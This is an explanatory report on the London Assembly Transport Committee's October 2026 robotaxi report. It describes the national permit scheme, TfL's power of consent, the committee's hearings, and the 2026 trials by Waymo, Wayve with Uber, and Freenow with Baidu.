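# The London Assembly's October 2026 report on autonomous passenger vehicles

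## The report, its authors and the bodies it addresses

On 12 October 2026 the London Assembly Transport Committee, chaired by Caroline Russell, published *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), a report on autonomous passenger vehicles, or robotaxis, which are cars that drive themselves and carry paying passengers. The committee's two main conclusions were that it "has not currently heard sufficient evidence to persuade it that London should ..." such services, and that national government should pass its power to permit them to Transport for London (TfL), the Mayor's transport authority. Wright (2026) quoted the first conclusion in full in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*.

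Companies already run robotaxis in several American and Chinese cities, and the committee says London could be the first city in Europe to have them. Three ventures want to launch there: Wayve, a British developer working with Uber; Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet; and Freenow, a Lyft-owned ride-booking platform working with the Chinese firm Baidu. Wright reported that none of them had formally applied for permission as of 15 October.

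### Who decides what

The Mayor of London, currently Sadiq Khan, sets transport policy for the capital, and TfL carries it out. The London Assembly is a separate body whose 25 elected members examine the Mayor's policies and programmes in public through meetings, site visits and investigations, as its Transport Committee explained in its *Call for evidence* (2026). The committee covers transport, paying particular attention to TfL and to progress on the Mayor's transport plan. Nine members from several parties sat on it when the inquiry opened: Russell, her deputy Elly Baker, Hina Bokhari, Neil Garratt, Bassam Mahfouz, Joan McCartney, Sem Moema, Keith Prince and Thomas Turrell.

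The Department for Transport (DfT) is the national ministry responsible for the law on automated vehicles. Since May 2026, companies that want to carry passengers in self-driving vehicles have been able to apply for an Automated Passenger Services (APS) permit. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) decides these applications for the Secretary of State for Transport. Simon Connick, a deputy director in the government's unit for automated vehicles, explained in a letter to Russell that a national agency applies the same safety standards across Great Britain, while local authorities consider local impacts (Connick, 2026, *Automated passenger services permitting in London*).

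The DVSA cannot grant an APS permit for a taxi-like service in London without TfL's consent. After that, the DVSA alone can vary, suspend or withdraw the permit, according to the London Assembly's *Robocabs in London* (2026), a notice for one of the committee's hearings. The Assembly's press office referred to this arrangement in its headline for the report's launch, "who's behind the wheel on Robocabs?" (London Assembly, *DfT v TfL*, 2026).

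### What the committee can and cannot compel

The committee's reports are not binding; it can recommend, publish and ask again. Neither the Mayor nor TfL could transfer the permit power even if both wanted to, because only national government can start that process. Connick had told Russell in June that there were "no plans to change these roles", though the DfT would keep the framework under review.

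TfL is drafting guidance for companies that want its consent, and Wright expects the committee's recommendations to inform that guidance. If they do, this is probably the most direct way for the report to change anything.

The Greater London Authority Act 1999, which set up both the Mayor and the Assembly, requires the Mayor to respond to proposals that the Assembly formally submits. It is less clear whether a recommendation in a committee's report counts as such a proposal, and in practice the committee relies on custom and persistence. When it reported on transport technology in the London Assembly's *Future Transport* (2018), TfL and the Deputy Mayor both replied in writing. The committee had to chase its March 2024 recommendation to the Mayor that TfL set out how it would consult people on its plans for the taxi and private hire trades. It asked for an update that October and later wrote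 again to two TfL directors, as the London Assembly Transport Committee (2025) recounted in a further letter.

### Licences, and who is driving

London has two kinds of car for hire. A taxi, or black cab, can pick up people who hail it in the street. A private hire vehicle, such as an Uber, can take only passengers who have booked in advance. Transport for London (TfL) licenses the driver and the vehicle in both trades. It also licenses private hire operators, the companies that accept bookings, so a lawful private hire trip needs three licences.

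Private hire is a much larger trade than black cabs. TfL had 106,468 licensed private hire drivers in 2024/25, up from 65,656 in 2013/14, according to figures from the London Assembly Transport Committee. Over the same period, the number of operators fell from 3,038 to 1,789, which TfL attributes partly to consolidation. The number of black cab drivers fell from 22,810 in 2014 to 14,800 in 2024, according to the trade magazine PHTM's *LONDON POLITICIANS TRIAL DRIVERLESS TAXIS IN ISLINGTON* (2026).

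One of the three private hire licences is for the driver, so nobody can hold it if the vehicle has no driver. According to TaxiPoint's *No autonomous vehicles currently meet TfL taxi and private hire licensing standards*, Andy Lord, TfL's Commissioner, told a session of the committee that no autonomous vehicle could currently meet the private hire requirements. This is why there is a separate national permit.

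The word "self-driving" blurs some legally important distinctions in how much of the driving a car does. Many new cars have driver assistance, such as lane-centring, which nudges the car back between the road markings, and adaptive cruise control, which keeps it at a distance from the vehicle in front. The person at the wheel is still the driver and is responsible for what the car does. Engineers grade automation from level zero (none) to level five (the car can drive anywhere, in any conditions). Driver assistance of this sort is level one or two, as Lewis (2026) explained in *Driverless cars in London*, a briefing for the Assembly's Research Unit. At level four, which includes Waymo's American robotaxis, the system can drive with very little human help and can bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself when something goes wrong.

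The DfT no longer uses the levels. It follows the Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies, which asked instead whether anyone in the vehicle has to be ready to take over. If so, that person is the "user-in-charge". They sit in the driving seat and are not liable for how the car drives while the system has control, but become liable once they take over. If nobody has to be ready, as in a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, the vehicle has no user-in-charge, and under the Commissions' scheme a licensed company is responsible for overseeing it.

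Uber and Wayve began offering supervised rides in London on 3 September 2026. The system drives, but a licensed private hire driver sits at the wheel and remains responsible for the car. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) describes the rides as private hire trips, in cars that keep their private hire licences. They therefore need no APS permit, and their launch does not mean that anyone has approved a driverless service in London.

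Test drives without passengers come under even looser rules. The committee wrote that the Government gives permission for this testing and that TfL has no say in it. But according to Connick's letter, a company needs no special permit to test on public roads as long as it obeys existing traffic law, insures the vehicle and has a competent, licensed person ready to take control at all times. That person is usually called a safety driver when they are in the vehicle. A government code of practice, which is not legally binding, adds expectations about training, safety planning and talking to local authorities.

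### The targets the committee used as its yardstick

In deciding on consent, a local authority may consider whether a service fits its existing policies. For London that means the Mayor's Transport Strategy, the statutory plan that the Mayor published in 2018. The committee named three of its targets in the inquiry's terms of reference:

- Vision Zero, the elimination of all deaths and serious injuries on London's roads by 2041;
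- a reduction in traffic of 10 to 15 per cent by 2041;
- 80 per cent of all trips on foot, by cycle or by public transport by 2041.

Robotaxi companies talk mostly about safety, which is the subject of Vision Zero. The other two targets are harder for them because a robotaxi trip is still a car trip. A passenger who would otherwise have taken the bus counts against the 80 per cent target, and every extra vehicle on the road counts against the target for cutting traffic. *Norway offers lessons for London on self driving taxis* (Waltham Forest Echo, 2026) reported similar concerns in the week of the first hearing. The effect depends largely on which trips robotaxis replace, and replacing trips people would have made in their own cars would not make the 80 per cent target harder to meet.

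### How the committee ran its inquiry

The committee published its terms of reference on 22 May 2026 in *Autonomous Passenger Vehicles in London* (2026). It set out to explore whether and how London could license robotaxis commercially, and what part the Mayor and TfL should play. It also aimed to understand the effects of robotaxis on taxi and private hire jobs, other road users and the Mayor's targets.

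In its call for evidence, open until 26 June, the committee asked anyone with knowledge of the subject five questions: how close robotaxis were, how they would cope with London's complicated roads, what effects they would have, what the Mayor and TfL should do and which powers they should seek, and what other countries had learned. Respondents included the business group BusinessLDN (2026) and the technology trade body techUK. The committee also wrote to Simon Lightwood, a transport minister, on 4 June to ask about the permit system. Connick's letter of 23 June was the reply.

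In June some members took a 15-minute ride through Islington in one of Wayve's cars, which Russell found smooth and "really quite dull", PHTM reported. She praised the car for obeying speed limits and keeping its distance from cyclists, though such a short ride in one borough does little to test the technology.

Public hearings followed on three days at City Hall. The Assembly announced the witnesses the day before each one, in *The rise of Robotaxis in London* (2026), *How safe are Robocabs?* (2026) and *Robocabs in London*.

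| Hearing | Subject | Invited witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | How robotaxis might work and what they might change | Thomas Ableman, former director for strategy and innovation at TfL; Jack Stilgoe, professor of science and technology policy at UCL; Glenn Lyons, professor of future mobility at UWE Bristol; Nick Reed, founder of the consultancy Reed Mobility and a member of the DfT's Science Advisory Council |
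| 24 June, first panel | Effects on other road users, including children, older people and disabled people | Siddartha Khastgir, head of safe autonomy at Warwick Manufacturing Group; Rebecca Posner, Research Institute for Disabled Consumers; Tom Bogdanowicz, London Cycling Campaign; Navi Sunnia, Transport for All |
| 24 June, second panel | The operators' plans | Sarah Gates, Wayve; Danny O'Gorman, Freenow; Ben Loewenstein, Waymo |
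| 14 July | TfL's role and its dealings with operators | Christina Calderato, director of strategy at TfL; Danny Price, TfL's director of sponsored services and regulatory compliance |

Those lists included no drivers and nobody from a drivers' union. The committee had met representatives of the private hire trade separately on 19 June, but members of the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain, which represents private hire drivers, repeatedly interrupted the 24 June hearing at City Hall from the public gallery. They objected to the threat to their livelihoods, the risks for passengers and the prospect of more congestion, and some asked why the committee had not invited licensed drivers to take part. The committee paused several times. Committee members and witnesses left the chamber for a while, and security officers removed the protesters, according to TaxiPoint's *DRIVERLESS RIDEHAIL*.

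After the fifth interruption, Russell appealed to the gallery, saying the committee had heard from drivers the week before and wanted to put their "serious and worrying points" to the companies, as reported in Newham Citizen's *Taxi drivers disrupt London Assembly inquiry into autonomous vehicles*. Baker, her deputy, said afterwards that the drivers felt "cut out of this conversation". Both had a point, because the committee had listened to the trade, but not at a public hearing with the operators present.

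The inquiry also drew on evidence from outside these three days. YouGov polled 1,053 Londoners for the committee between 12 and 19 June and found 42 per cent opposed to robotaxis and 29 per cent in favour, EconoTimes reported. The committee took evidence from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there. In the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026), Russell also mentioned experts from Oslo.

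In that statement, on 5 August, Russell said the report was due "in the next few weeks", but it took almost ten weeks to appear. By October the committee had narrowed its focus from the broad questions of May to what TfL should consider before it gives or refuses consent. The longest part of the report covers possible criteria, including road danger, congestion, accessibility, passenger safety and dealings with the emergency services. The chapters that follow cover the taxi and private hire trades and London's longer-term use of the technology.

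## How national government came to hold the permit power, 2018 to May 2026

### What the committee expected in 2018

The Transport Committee examined driverless cars in its February 2018 report on transport technology. Keith Prince chaired the committee then, and Caroline Russell was a member. Both were on the committee again for the 2026 inquiry.

In 2018 the committee thought there was a lot of hype about driverless cars. The Chancellor of the Exchequer had predicted in November 2017 that fully driverless cars would be on British roads by 2021. The London Assembly report put widespread use between 2030 and 2040. Natasha Merat, a professor at the University of Leeds, had given the committee the same dates for a car that could take her from A to B without her intervening. She thought the technology was only part of the problem, because people also had to trust the cars and be able to afford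 them.

The London Assembly's press office made the report's forecast sound firmer than it was. It wrote in the press release, *London unprepared for 2040 transport* (2018), that driverless cars "won't be on the road until the 2030s at least".

The Chancellor was wrong. The committee's forecast has held up so far, since even a successful pilot in 2027 would fall far short of widespread use. The press office's version looks much weaker, because one approved pilot before 2030 would disprove it.

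The bigger gap in the 2018 report was that the committee made no recommendation on who should license driverless taxis, though it proposed a London-wide licence for dockless bikes and new rules for app-based buses. Only two of its eight recommendations were mainly about autonomous vehicles. In those, the committee asked TfL to update its strategy for car clubs and to review what autonomous buses would mean for London. Yet it had criticised TfL for being unprepared for Uber, and regretted that London had begun lobbying for stronger private hire powers only after Uber had grown. Similarly, by the time the committee asked for TfL to have the permit power for robotaxis, Parliament had already given it to ministers.

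### Why the Law Commissions recommended a national permit

The work that led to the national permit also began in 2018. The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, the government unit where Simon Connick is a deputy director, asked the two Law Commissions to review the law on self-driving vehicles, according to SCL's *Law Commissions publish results of automated vehicles project* (2022). The Commissions consulted three times. The second consultation paper, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2019), was about passenger services and public transport. The Commissions published their final report in January 2022.

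Taxi, private hire and bus laws were all written for vehicles with a responsible person inside. The Commissions thought these laws still worked for a self-driving car with a user-in-charge in the driving seat, but without one, it was unclear whether they applied. In the summary published by the Scottish Law Commission, the two bodies warned that this uncertainty could lead a determined company to exploit the gaps and run a service with no licence, while a more cautious one might stay away for fear of needing a licence it could not get.

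The DfT later made much the same case for its permit scheme. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the evidence behind new regulations, summarised the DfT's concern that a company acting in bad faith might "chance a deployment" without any licence.

Connick gave the Transport Committee another example of how self-driving cars make the old categories hard to tell apart. A car club rents out a car that the customer drives, while a private hire company supplies a car with a driver. If the car can drive itself to the customer and then to the destination, the two differ little. Connick added that licensing would have to be adapted specifically for self-driving vehicles and their effect on safety. He wrote that the need for consistency and expertise was a key reason for the Commissions' recommendation.

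The gap in the old licensing laws is a good reason to create a new permit, but TfL could have issued it as easily as a national agency. The case for national control rests on consistency and expertise. It is strongest for the car itself, because it makes little sense for each city to decide separately whether the same software can drive safely. Under the scheme that followed, however, one national agency assesses the driving system and another decides on the passenger permit, in a separate process. The case for also deciding on the passenger service nationally is weaker, though a single agency can at least build up experience of judging operators. The committee set out its own objections in its October 2026 report.

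The Commissions had also proposed a more tentative scheme than the one Parliament created. They recommended "interim passenger permits", which would let a few services start so that government could gather evidence before designing a permanent system. They thought too little was known about protecting passengers from each other when there is no driver, or about helping people who depend on one, such as an older passenger who might need someone to walk them from their front door to the car. They listed congestion as another unsettled issue.

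### What Part 5 of the 2024 Act does

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law on 20 May 2024. Part 5, which covers passenger permits, does not describe them as interim, and the DfT intends to keep using them once the rest of the Act is in force.

A permit can cover any service that carries passengers in a vehicle designed or adapted to travel autonomously. It can also cover a trial meant to develop such vehicles, so a service with a safety driver can qualify. Each permit must state where it applies, which vehicles it covers, how long it lasts and any conditions. The conditions can limit the service or oblige the company to do something. The Act provides for civil sanctions, including fines, against a company that breaks an obligation.

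In England the Secretary of State for Transport has the power to grant permits. Scottish and Welsh ministers have it for taxi-like services in their own countries, but the Act does not divide it below the national level. The Act also lets ministers pass the work to the traffic commissioners, who regulate bus and coach operators, but Part 5 has no similar provision for TfL. The DVSA does the work for now, and TaxiPoint reported that Lord Hendy, a transport minister, had confirmed that the government was still deciding whether to pass it to the commissioners.

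While a company runs a service within the terms of its permit, the law does not treat its cars as taxis, private hire vehicles or buses. The Private Hire Vehicles (London) Act 1998 therefore does not apply, so the service does not need a licensed driver. TfL also loses its usual controls over private hire and is left with the power to give or refuse consent.

Under the Act, if the service would need a taxi or private hire licence with a person driving, every authority that issues those licences in the area must consent. If it would be a local bus service in an area where a public body controls the bus network through franchising, that body must consent.

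| Service | Whose consent is necessary | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Like a taxi or private hire vehicle, in London | TfL, as the licensing authority | 85 |
| Like a local bus, in London | TfL, as the franchising body | 86 |
| Like a taxi or private hire vehicle, elsewhere in England | Each taxi and private hire licensing authority in the area | 85 |
| Like a local bus, elsewhere in England | The franchising authority if the service falls within its scheme; otherwise nobody | 86 |

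The DfT expects most services to resemble private hire, with passengers booking through an app. London's robotaxis would therefore need TfL's consent under section 85. A service that also carried passengers into Hertfordshire would need consent from the licensing authority there too.

An authority has six weeks to answer a written request for consent, including the day of the request. If it does not answer, or refuses without giving written reasons, it counts as having consented. The Act sets no criteria for the decision, so TfL can decide what matters.

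Connick told the committee that local traffic authorities, including TfL and "appropriate London Boroughs", have a formal role in considering local impacts. They do, but the boroughs' role is much weaker than TfL's. Under section 87, the national authority must consult any traffic authorities and emergency services that it thinks the permit is likely to affect substantially. The boroughs are the traffic authorities for most London streets, so they can expect to be consulted, but they cannot block a permit. Councils in many other parts of England can block one because they license taxis and private hire vehicles, which TfL does in London.

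The authority must consider whether granting a permit would improve understanding of how to design and provide these services for older and disabled passengers. Every permit must require the company to publish reports on how it meets those passengers' needs and keeps passengers safe. Neither duty guarantees that the cars will be accessible, although the authority could make that a condition of the permit.

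Permit conditions can also require a company to share information with public authorities or with private businesses such as insurers. Anyone who receives the information commits an offence if they pass it on or use it for another purpose without legal authority, although there are some defences. Part 5 gives TfL no automatic right to a company's data, so TfL would have to rely on permit conditions or on an agreement made before it consented.

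### Bringing the permits forward to spring 2026

The government plans to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027. On 10 June 2025 it announced that it would start the passenger permits early, in spring 2026, to allow small pilots. It wanted to learn from the pilots before completing the rules, and to encourage companies to invest in Britain.

The Act's new system for authorising self-driving vehicles would not be ready for the pilots, so the DfT relied on older laws. During the pilots, a vehicle qualifies as self-driving by being on a list kept under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, and gets exemptions from ordinary vehicle rules through powers dating from 1988. A pilot therefore needs approvals under several laws, and TfL has a say in only one of them.

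The Department for Transport (DfT) consulted on the permit rules from 21 July to 28 September 2025. It received 169 responses, including 84 from individuals and 25 from local authorities, according to its *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026). Just over half of those who answered the question supported a five-year maximum for permits, the same as for private hire operators' licences. Those who objected mostly wanted permits of a year or less because the technology was changing fast. The DfT kept the five-year limit but said pilot permits would last around 12 to 18 months.

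Opinion was more divided on fees. The DfT proposed not to charge for applications at first because it did not yet know what the scheme would cost to run. Of the 17 local authorities that answered, 12 disagreed, most often because they worried about how to pay for deciding on consent. A trade journal said it was unfair that large multinational companies would apply for free while competing with taxi and private hire firms that pay for their licences. The DfT went ahead without fees but intends to introduce them after the Act is fully in force.

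The government laid the regulations before Parliament on 23 April 2026. In *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, Lightwood (2026) told MPs that the government had made only one change after the consultation, which allowed companies to share a wider range of information with emergency responders. In *Expert comment on the Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations*, Siddartha Khastgir (2026), who later gave evidence to the Transport Committee, called the regulations a "landmark moment for the UK" and welcomed the clear legal route they gave commercial services.

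The permit regulations, SI 2026/439, came into force on 15 May. Separate regulations brought Part 5 of the Act into force on the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026) records that the permit regulations went through the negative procedure, which means they could become law without a vote unless MPs or peers objected. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee drew them to the special attention of the House in its *2nd Report* (2026), when they had already been in force for a week.

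### One London application from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to run 30 driverless cars in Southwark and let passengers book them through an app. It has no permit yet, and its cars have never driven in London.

#### Testing

The company first tests without passengers, which requires no permit from TfL or anyone else. A car that breaks vehicle construction rules may still need an exemption, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Vehicles Trialling*. The person who must be ready to take control can be outside the car.

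TfL cannot stop the tests. The government's code of practice is not binding, but ignoring it could count against a company in legal proceedings after a crash.

The company can carry paying passengers at this point by using licensed private hire drivers and vehicles, as Uber and Wayve do for their supervised rides. It has to apply to the pilot scheme before it can remove the safety driver.

#### Approval of the car

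The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), which is part of the DfT, assesses the car. The process has three parts, described in the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026):

- The car needs ordinary vehicle approval so that the company can register it. A car with no steering wheel or driver's seat would probably fail, because the approval rules do not yet cater for such designs.
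- It needs a vehicle special order, which exempts it from rules it cannot follow. The obvious one is the rule against leaving a vehicle unattended.
- The Secretary of State must add it to the list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves in at least some circumstances.

The company has to show that its driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and can do all the driving without anyone monitoring it. It sets out its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. The VCA checks that evidence and the company's safety procedures, then runs some of its own tests in simulation, on a track and on roads. Staff in a remote control room may send guidance to the car when it gets stuck, but they may not drive it.

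The listing can restrict where and when the car drives itself, for example by covering only certain streets or excluding driving in snow. Once the car is on the list, its insurer is liable for accidents it causes while driving itself.

TfL has no part in any of this. The DfT tells local authorities in its guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), that they do not have to assess whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. TfL could still refuse consent on safety grounds such as dangerous pick-up points, since the Act does not limit its reasons.

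#### Talking to TfL and applying to the DVSA

The company can apply to the DVSA for its APS permit while the VCA is still assessing the car. It pays no fee. It must show that it is fit to run the service, has enough money and can operate safely. Its application should cover, among other things:

- the area, the vehicles and where they will park between trips;
- how it will help disabled and older passengers;
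- how staff will deal with emergencies, complaints and passengers who feel unsafe;
- what it has discussed with TfL and other local bodies, and what it changed as a result.

The DVSA examines the paperwork, visits the company's operations and inspects the vehicles.

The company should have spoken to TfL well before this. The law does not require these early talks, but TfL has the most room to bargain during them. They have no deadline, and the DfT suggests that authorities consider the size of the fleet, operating hours, pick-up points, and what the cars do between passengers. TfL could say, for instance, that it would consent to 15 cars but not 30, or that it wanted data on empty miles. The company could then change its plans before the DVSA made its formal request.

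After that request, TfL can no longer negotiate, because the DfT treats consent as a yes or no to the application as it stands. TfL cannot, for example, consent on condition that the company halves its fleet, so TfL has to make any such demand earlier.

#### Six weeks to decide

If the DVSA asks TfL for consent on Monday 1 March 2027, TfL has until Sunday 11 April to answer. If TfL consents, the DVSA can continue. If TfL refuses and gives written reasons, the application ends, even if the VCA and DVSA are satisfied with everything else. If TfL misses the date, the application goes ahead as if TfL had consented.

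If the DVSA thinks the service is likely to affect Southwark Council's roads substantially, it must also consult the council. It must do the same for any emergency services it thinks are likely to be substantially affected. The council might object to cars waiting on a narrow street, or ask how the company would move one that had broken down. The DVSA could respond by adding a condition, refusing the permit, or granting it despite the council's objections. TfL is also a traffic authority, for London's main roads, so the DVSA may have to consult it as well as ask for its consent.

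At this stage, TfL can veto the service for reasons of its own choosing, and the law gives the company no specific right of appeal. The company might dispute a refusal through TfL's internal procedures, and could presumably ask a court to review whether TfL had acted lawfully. But TfL has only six weeks to decide, and several of its teams may be involved, so how well it uses the veto will depend heavily on its preparation.

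#### Running the service

If TfL consents, the DVSA still decides whether to grant the permit and on what conditions. It cannot use those conditions to change the service TfL agreed to.

The company must report serious incidents, including all collisions, within 24 hours of learning about them. It must also monitor how far its cars travel, including empty miles, and send the DVSA regular reports. The Department for Transport plans to ask companies to sign data-sharing agreements that may let it pass non-personal information to local authorities, researchers and the public. TfL may get useful data this way, but the DfT controls the terms.

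The police and local authorities can still enforce ordinary traffic rules. If a car stops illegally, for example, they may send a penalty notice to its registered keeper. The DfT plans a website where authorities can report these penalties to the DVSA, which is the only body that can take action against the permit.

#### Changing, suspending or withdrawing the permit

Once a permit is granted, TfL's role in changing it depends on who wants the change. If the company asks to expand from 30 cars to 100, the DVSA needs TfL's consent again, with the same six-week limit. The London Assembly left this out when it said that the DVSA alone could vary a permit after granting it. This could be one of TfL's most useful powers, because TfL could agree to a small fleet and withhold consent to a larger one until it had seen the results.

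TfL cannot veto a change that the DVSA imposes against the company's wishes. The DVSA must notify TfL and the company, explain its reasons and consider their responses. The draft of *The Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026) lists the grounds for imposing a change, including breaking a permit condition, serious or repeated traffic offences, serious safety concerns, repeated disruption to traffic and unacceptable delays to emergency workers.

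In an urgent case, the DVSA can suspend the permit immediately and hear from TfL and the company afterwards. Most respondents to the DfT's consultation supported this, although a technology trade association wanted "repeated" offences defined more clearly, so that companies would not lose permits over minor ones.

TfL cannot use these powers itself. If one of the company's cars kept blocking a bus lane in Southwark, TfL could complain and send evidence, but it would have to persuade the DVSA to act.

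#### Appeals and renewal

The company has 28 days to ask for an internal review if the DVSA refuses, suspends or withdraws its permit, or imposes a condition the company dislikes. TfL and the boroughs have no equivalent right. A review would not help the company if TfL had refused consent, because the DVSA cannot grant the permit without it.

A company can apply to renew its permit between six and two months before it runs out. If it applies in time, the permit stays valid until the DVSA decides, up to the five-year maximum. It is unclear whether TfL must consent again. The Act requires consent when the DVSA proposes to "grant" a permit, and the draft regulations require it again for changes the company requests, but the rule on renewals does not mention it. This could matter quite soon for pilots lasting only 12 to 18 months.

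The process should become simpler when the whole Act takes effect. The DfT intends to replace the 2018 list with a full authorisation system for self-driving vehicles, in which one company takes responsibility for the driving technology and a licensed operator oversees journeys with no user-in-charge. The same company can do both. The DfT also expects to bar those operators from carrying passengers without an APS permit. Companies could then no longer try to run a driverless service under taxi or private hire law, which is difficult but still possible during the pilots.

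## Trials and supervised rides in London during 2026

The government opened applications for APS permits on 15 May 2026, hoping that small driverless pilots would soon follow. By early December the three ventures that want to run robotaxis in London still had a person in every car, and only Wayve and Uber were carrying paying passengers.

| Venture | Car | Area | Person in the car | Paying passengers |
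|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Jaguar I-Pace | Parts of 19 boroughs and the City of London | Trained specialist at the wheel | None yet; the company was aiming for late 2026 |
| Wayve with Uber | Ford Mustang Mach-E | All of London except airports | Licensed private hire driver at the wheel | Since 3 September 2026 |
| Freenow with Baidu | Apollo Go RT6 | Brent, to begin with | Safety operator | Expected in 2027 |

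Bolt, another ride-booking company, has also announced plans for London but given few details, according to newmobility.news' *London clears Wayve and Uber for supervised robotaxi rides* (2026).

### Waymo's tests

In October 2025 Waymo (2025) announced plans to offer rides in London in 2026 "with no human behind the wheel". Customers would book through Waymo's app, and a company called Moove would help run the fleet. Uber customers can book Waymo's cars in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, but the two companies will compete in London.

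The planned test area covered 259 square kilometres, about a sixth of Greater London, according to newmobility.news' *Waymo to launch self-driving taxis in London in 2026* (2025). It extended into 19 boroughs and the City of London, according to Highways News' *Waymo announces 19 London Boroughs (and the City of London)*. On 8 December 2025, Waymo posted on social media that its cars were driving in London. LBC's *Waymo's self-driving robotaxis arrive in London ahead of 2026 UK launch* listed Barking and Dagenham, Brent, Camden, Ealing and Greenwich among the places where drivers had spotted them.

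In the first of three phases, Waymo's staff did all the driving while the cars mapped the streets and collected data. In the second, the system would drive with a safety driver at the wheel, and Waymo hoped to be fully operational in the last quarter of 2026 if regulators agreed, according to Coast FM's *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'* (2026).

The second phase had begun by 14 April, when Waymo (2026) announced that its system was driving in London with trained specialists at the wheel. The company had already tested the cars on closed courses, and local staff had driven them tens of thousands of miles on London's roads. Waymo used what it learned from those miles to train the system in a simulated London. *Waymo starts autonomous drive testing in London* (Leggett, 2026) reported that the company still planned to carry passengers later in the year.

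Each car has 29 cameras, six radars and five lidar units, which measure distance with laser pulses. A photograph taken in the City in March shows that at least one car was left-hand drive (Stonham, 2026, *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London*).

Reports of the fleet's size vary. Coast FM put it at about 24 cars in January, as did the London Assembly Transport Committee in its terms of reference in May. By August, newmobility.news put it at about 100. Saswat Panigrahi, Waymo's chief product officer, had also mentioned 100 cars in City AM's *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, not long after the system began driving in London. He was explaining why a fleet of that size has to work with the police and ambulance services, so his remark is not quite a count. The fleet clearly grew during the year, and the committee's figure may already have been out of date when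 it was published.

Even 100 cars would be a small operation for Waymo. The committee noted that the company was providing about 500,000 paid rides a week in the United States with more than 3,000 vehicles.

### Freenow and Baidu in Brent

Freenow and Baidu started later and did not plan to carry passengers in 2026. They began road tests in Brent, in north-west London, on 28 July. Dent (2026) noted in *Lyft and Baidu start testing robotaxis in London* that Baidu had promised the tests the year before. Brent has both urban and suburban roads, according to IT之家's report on Freenow's announcement, *百度萝卜快跑启动英国伦敦Robotaxi车辆测试，2027年搭载公众乘客* (2026).

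Baidu and Lyft are testing the RT6, which Baidu designed as a robotaxi. Waymo and Wayve instead add their equipment to ordinary production models. A safety operator rides in each RT6 during the tests, and the partners hope to open the service to the public from 2027 if regulators approve, according to Telecompaper's *Baidu, Lyft start testing autonomous ride-hailing platform in London*. Lyft will handle bookings and daily operations, while Baidu supplies the cars and technical support.

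The partners have been less clear about whether the first passengers will ride without a driver. When they showed an RT6 in London on 22 October, they aimed to have cars running with nobody at the wheel during 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026). About a week later, EconoTimes reported that they expected public rides in 2027 but had not said whether those rides would be driverless. They could meet both goals and still begin with supervised rides, as Uber and Wayve did.

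### Wayve's different approach to driving

Wayve has tested on London's streets since 2018, a year after its founding. Its Mach-E has six cameras and some radar, but no lidar. The system does not use a detailed map prepared in advance. Wayve trains it on driving experience and expects it to handle places it has not seen before. The company says the system has done so in more than 500 cities.

This probably helps explain why Uber could offer Wayve's cars across nearly all of London from the first day, while Waymo began by mapping a defined area. Having a driver at the wheel also makes a wide area easier to serve, because a person can take over wherever the system struggles, so the size of the area is weak evidence that the cars could cover all of it without a driver.

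### What Andy Lord said in the spring

In spring 2026, before the government had published the details of the permit scheme, the Transport Committee questioned Andy Lord, TfL's Commissioner, and Seb Dance, the Deputy Mayor for Transport. Lord said that autonomous vehicles could already use London's roads, but that to carry paying passengers they would have to meet the private hire requirements. "Currently no driverless vehicle can do that as it stands," he said, as TaxiPoint reported.

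TaxiPoint's headline gave this more broadly as "no autonomous vehicles". A car that drives itself with a licensed driver at the wheel is autonomous in the everyday sense, but it is not driverless. Lord had not ruled out such cars, so TfL did not have to reverse its position when it licensed Wayve's a few months later.

Lord's answer was weaker when Caroline Russell asked whether TfL could block a robotaxi service. He believed that the companies would have to meet TfL's existing requirements, and that TfL could refuse a licence to any that did not. OnLondon's *'Robocars' will have to obey London rules, says TfL chief Andy Lord* pointed out that private hire law need not apply to a service with an APS permit. TfL would have to block such a service by refusing consent instead.

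Lord warned that the law might give the DfT more control over autonomous vehicles than TfL. By 29 April, Stonham was describing a "standoff" between Sadiq Khan and the Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander.

Lord also told the committee that no trial involved TfL and that, as far as he knew, there was no commercial trial. PHTM reported that TfL had told the ADCU, a drivers' union, that no operator had formally approached TfL. The union wanted to know whether safety drivers would need private hire licences and who would be liable if something went wrong.

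### How TfL could license Wayve's cars in August

On 5 August, it emerged that TfL had licensed some of Wayve's Mach-Es as private hire vehicles. Their drivers also need licences and remain responsible for the car throughout the trip.

The cars could be licensed because existing private hire law allowed this arrangement. Of the three licences a trip needs, Uber already held the operator's and Wayve's safety drivers held their own, so only the cars still needed licences. TfL had explained in a statement to *London's driverless revolution* that, under government guidance, a vehicle can still be licensed for private hire if it keeps a driver who is responsible for the driving, but TfL must approve any modifications to the vehicle.

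The modifications to these cars included camera pods on the roof and mirrors, and small radar units (Ingham, 2026, *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*). A TfL spokesperson said experts had assessed the modifications and found that "they do not compromise passenger safety" (Radio X, 2026, *Uber robotaxis set for London debut after getting minicab licences*). Uber said inspectors had confirmed that the cars met all of TfL's standards.

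TfL confirmed that it had licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, not as automated vehicles. Such a licence is a much narrower finding than a judgement that the cars can drive themselves safely.

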